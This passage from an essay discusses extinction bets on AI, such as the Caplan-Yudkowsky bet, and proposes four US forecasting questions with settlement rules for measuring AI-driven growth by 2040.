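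In bets on extinction, one side usually pays in advance, because no one could collect afterwards. Caplan (2017) paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. If the official price index has become "totally bogus", they will agree on another or ask a third party. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid Greg Colbourn $250, and that Colbourn will owe him $500 on the same date if the world hasn't ended. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes another bet, in which Colbourn accepted €10,000 in advance as a donation.

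If Caplan could otherwise earn 2% a year after inflation, he comes out ahead on average when his chance of losing the money is below about 35% in the 2017 bet, or 46% in the 2026 one. That chance includes the end of the world, default and forgetfulness. The economist Scott Sumner commented that without the public debate, the 2017 bet is "really just a loan", since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Caplan largely agrees, and calls it mainly a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5%.

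For bets on growth, payment in advance works even less well. Suppose a sceptic pays an optimist $1,000 in 2026, and the optimist repays $1,650 in 2040 only if growth has been ordinary. The terms are fair if fast growth has a 20% chance and the real interest rate is 2%. A bank lending her the same $1,000 would want $1,320 back in either case. Compared with the loan, the bet saves her $1,320 if growth is fast and costs her an extra $330 if growth is ordinary. If she expects fast growth to make her very rich, she should take the loan, because she would hardly notice the $1,320.

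Shares are therefore the better prize for 2040. An organiser could also ask for forecasts for 2028 and 2030 and pay for their accuracy while forecasters still care about money.

### Four questions for 2040

A usable version of the original question needs several measures, because none covers all three of output, living standards and physical scale. The four below are for the United States.

| Question | How to settle it | Fallback |
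|---|---|---|
| How many times its 2025 level will real GDP per human be? | BEA's chain-weighted GDP, divided by the human population | A panel builds a Fisher index, chained yearly, from the best prices available, and also publishes growth at 2025 and 2040 prices |
| How many times its 2025 level will the median human's real consumption be? | The Consumer Expenditure Survey, plus goods and services people receive free, adjusted for consumer prices | A survey of 2,000 households, with what they used valued at 2025 prices |
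| How many times its 2025 level will energy use per human be, in total and in homes? | Energy Information Administration data, counting solar and wind power as the electricity delivered | Meter readings, fuel records and satellite images of power plants |
| What yearly income in 2025 would have made life as good as it is in 2040? | The median answer from 2,000 adults aged 35 or over, who may answer "no income would" | Life expectancy at birth |

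The same rules apply to all four:

- A human is a living biological human. Whatever AI systems buy or use is an input or an investment, even if the law makes them persons.
- The United States means its territory on 1 January 2026, plus equipment at sea or in space that its residents control. A business with no country belongs to the country where most of its human owners live. If it has no human owners, the panel reports its output separately.
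- The figures that count are those available on 1 January 2042, and later revisions change nothing. If an agency has changed its method, both years must use the same one.
- The organiser names three panel members and an ordered list of substitutes in advance. *Long list of AI questions* similarly leaves some answers to the best estimate of a "resolution council". Here the middle of the panel's three estimates decides. If more than half of output has no usable price, the panel cancels the GDP question and keeps the other three.

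Each forecaster gives a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile, first across all scenarios and then assuming a condition is met. She also gives the probability of that condition. The condition could be that AI agents complete at least 95% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard by the end of 2030, up from 41.3% in November 2026. The index doesn't test robots, so a forecaster can assume the condition is met and still doubt that robots will work well.

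Forecasters give a separate probability that fewer than a million humans will live in the territory in 2040, and in their other answers they assume at least a million will. Otherwise, some would enter zero for extinction and others would ignore it, and nobody could tell from the median how they had treated it.

The fallbacks measure slightly different things from the figures they replace. Consumption valued at 2025 prices, for example, will look higher, and it needs a separate rule for goods that didn't exist in 2025. Answers to the income question also depend on how well people remember 2025.

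Two forecasters could both answer "ten times today's level" to the original question while expecting very different lives for the median American. One expects a few companies to own robots that mostly build more robots. She forecasts ten times the GDP per human but only 1.3 times the median consumption, with fifteen times the energy use and almost none of the added output in housing. The other expects cheap medicine, software and housing for everyone. He forecasts the same GDP per human, but with eight times the median consumption and only twice the energy use.
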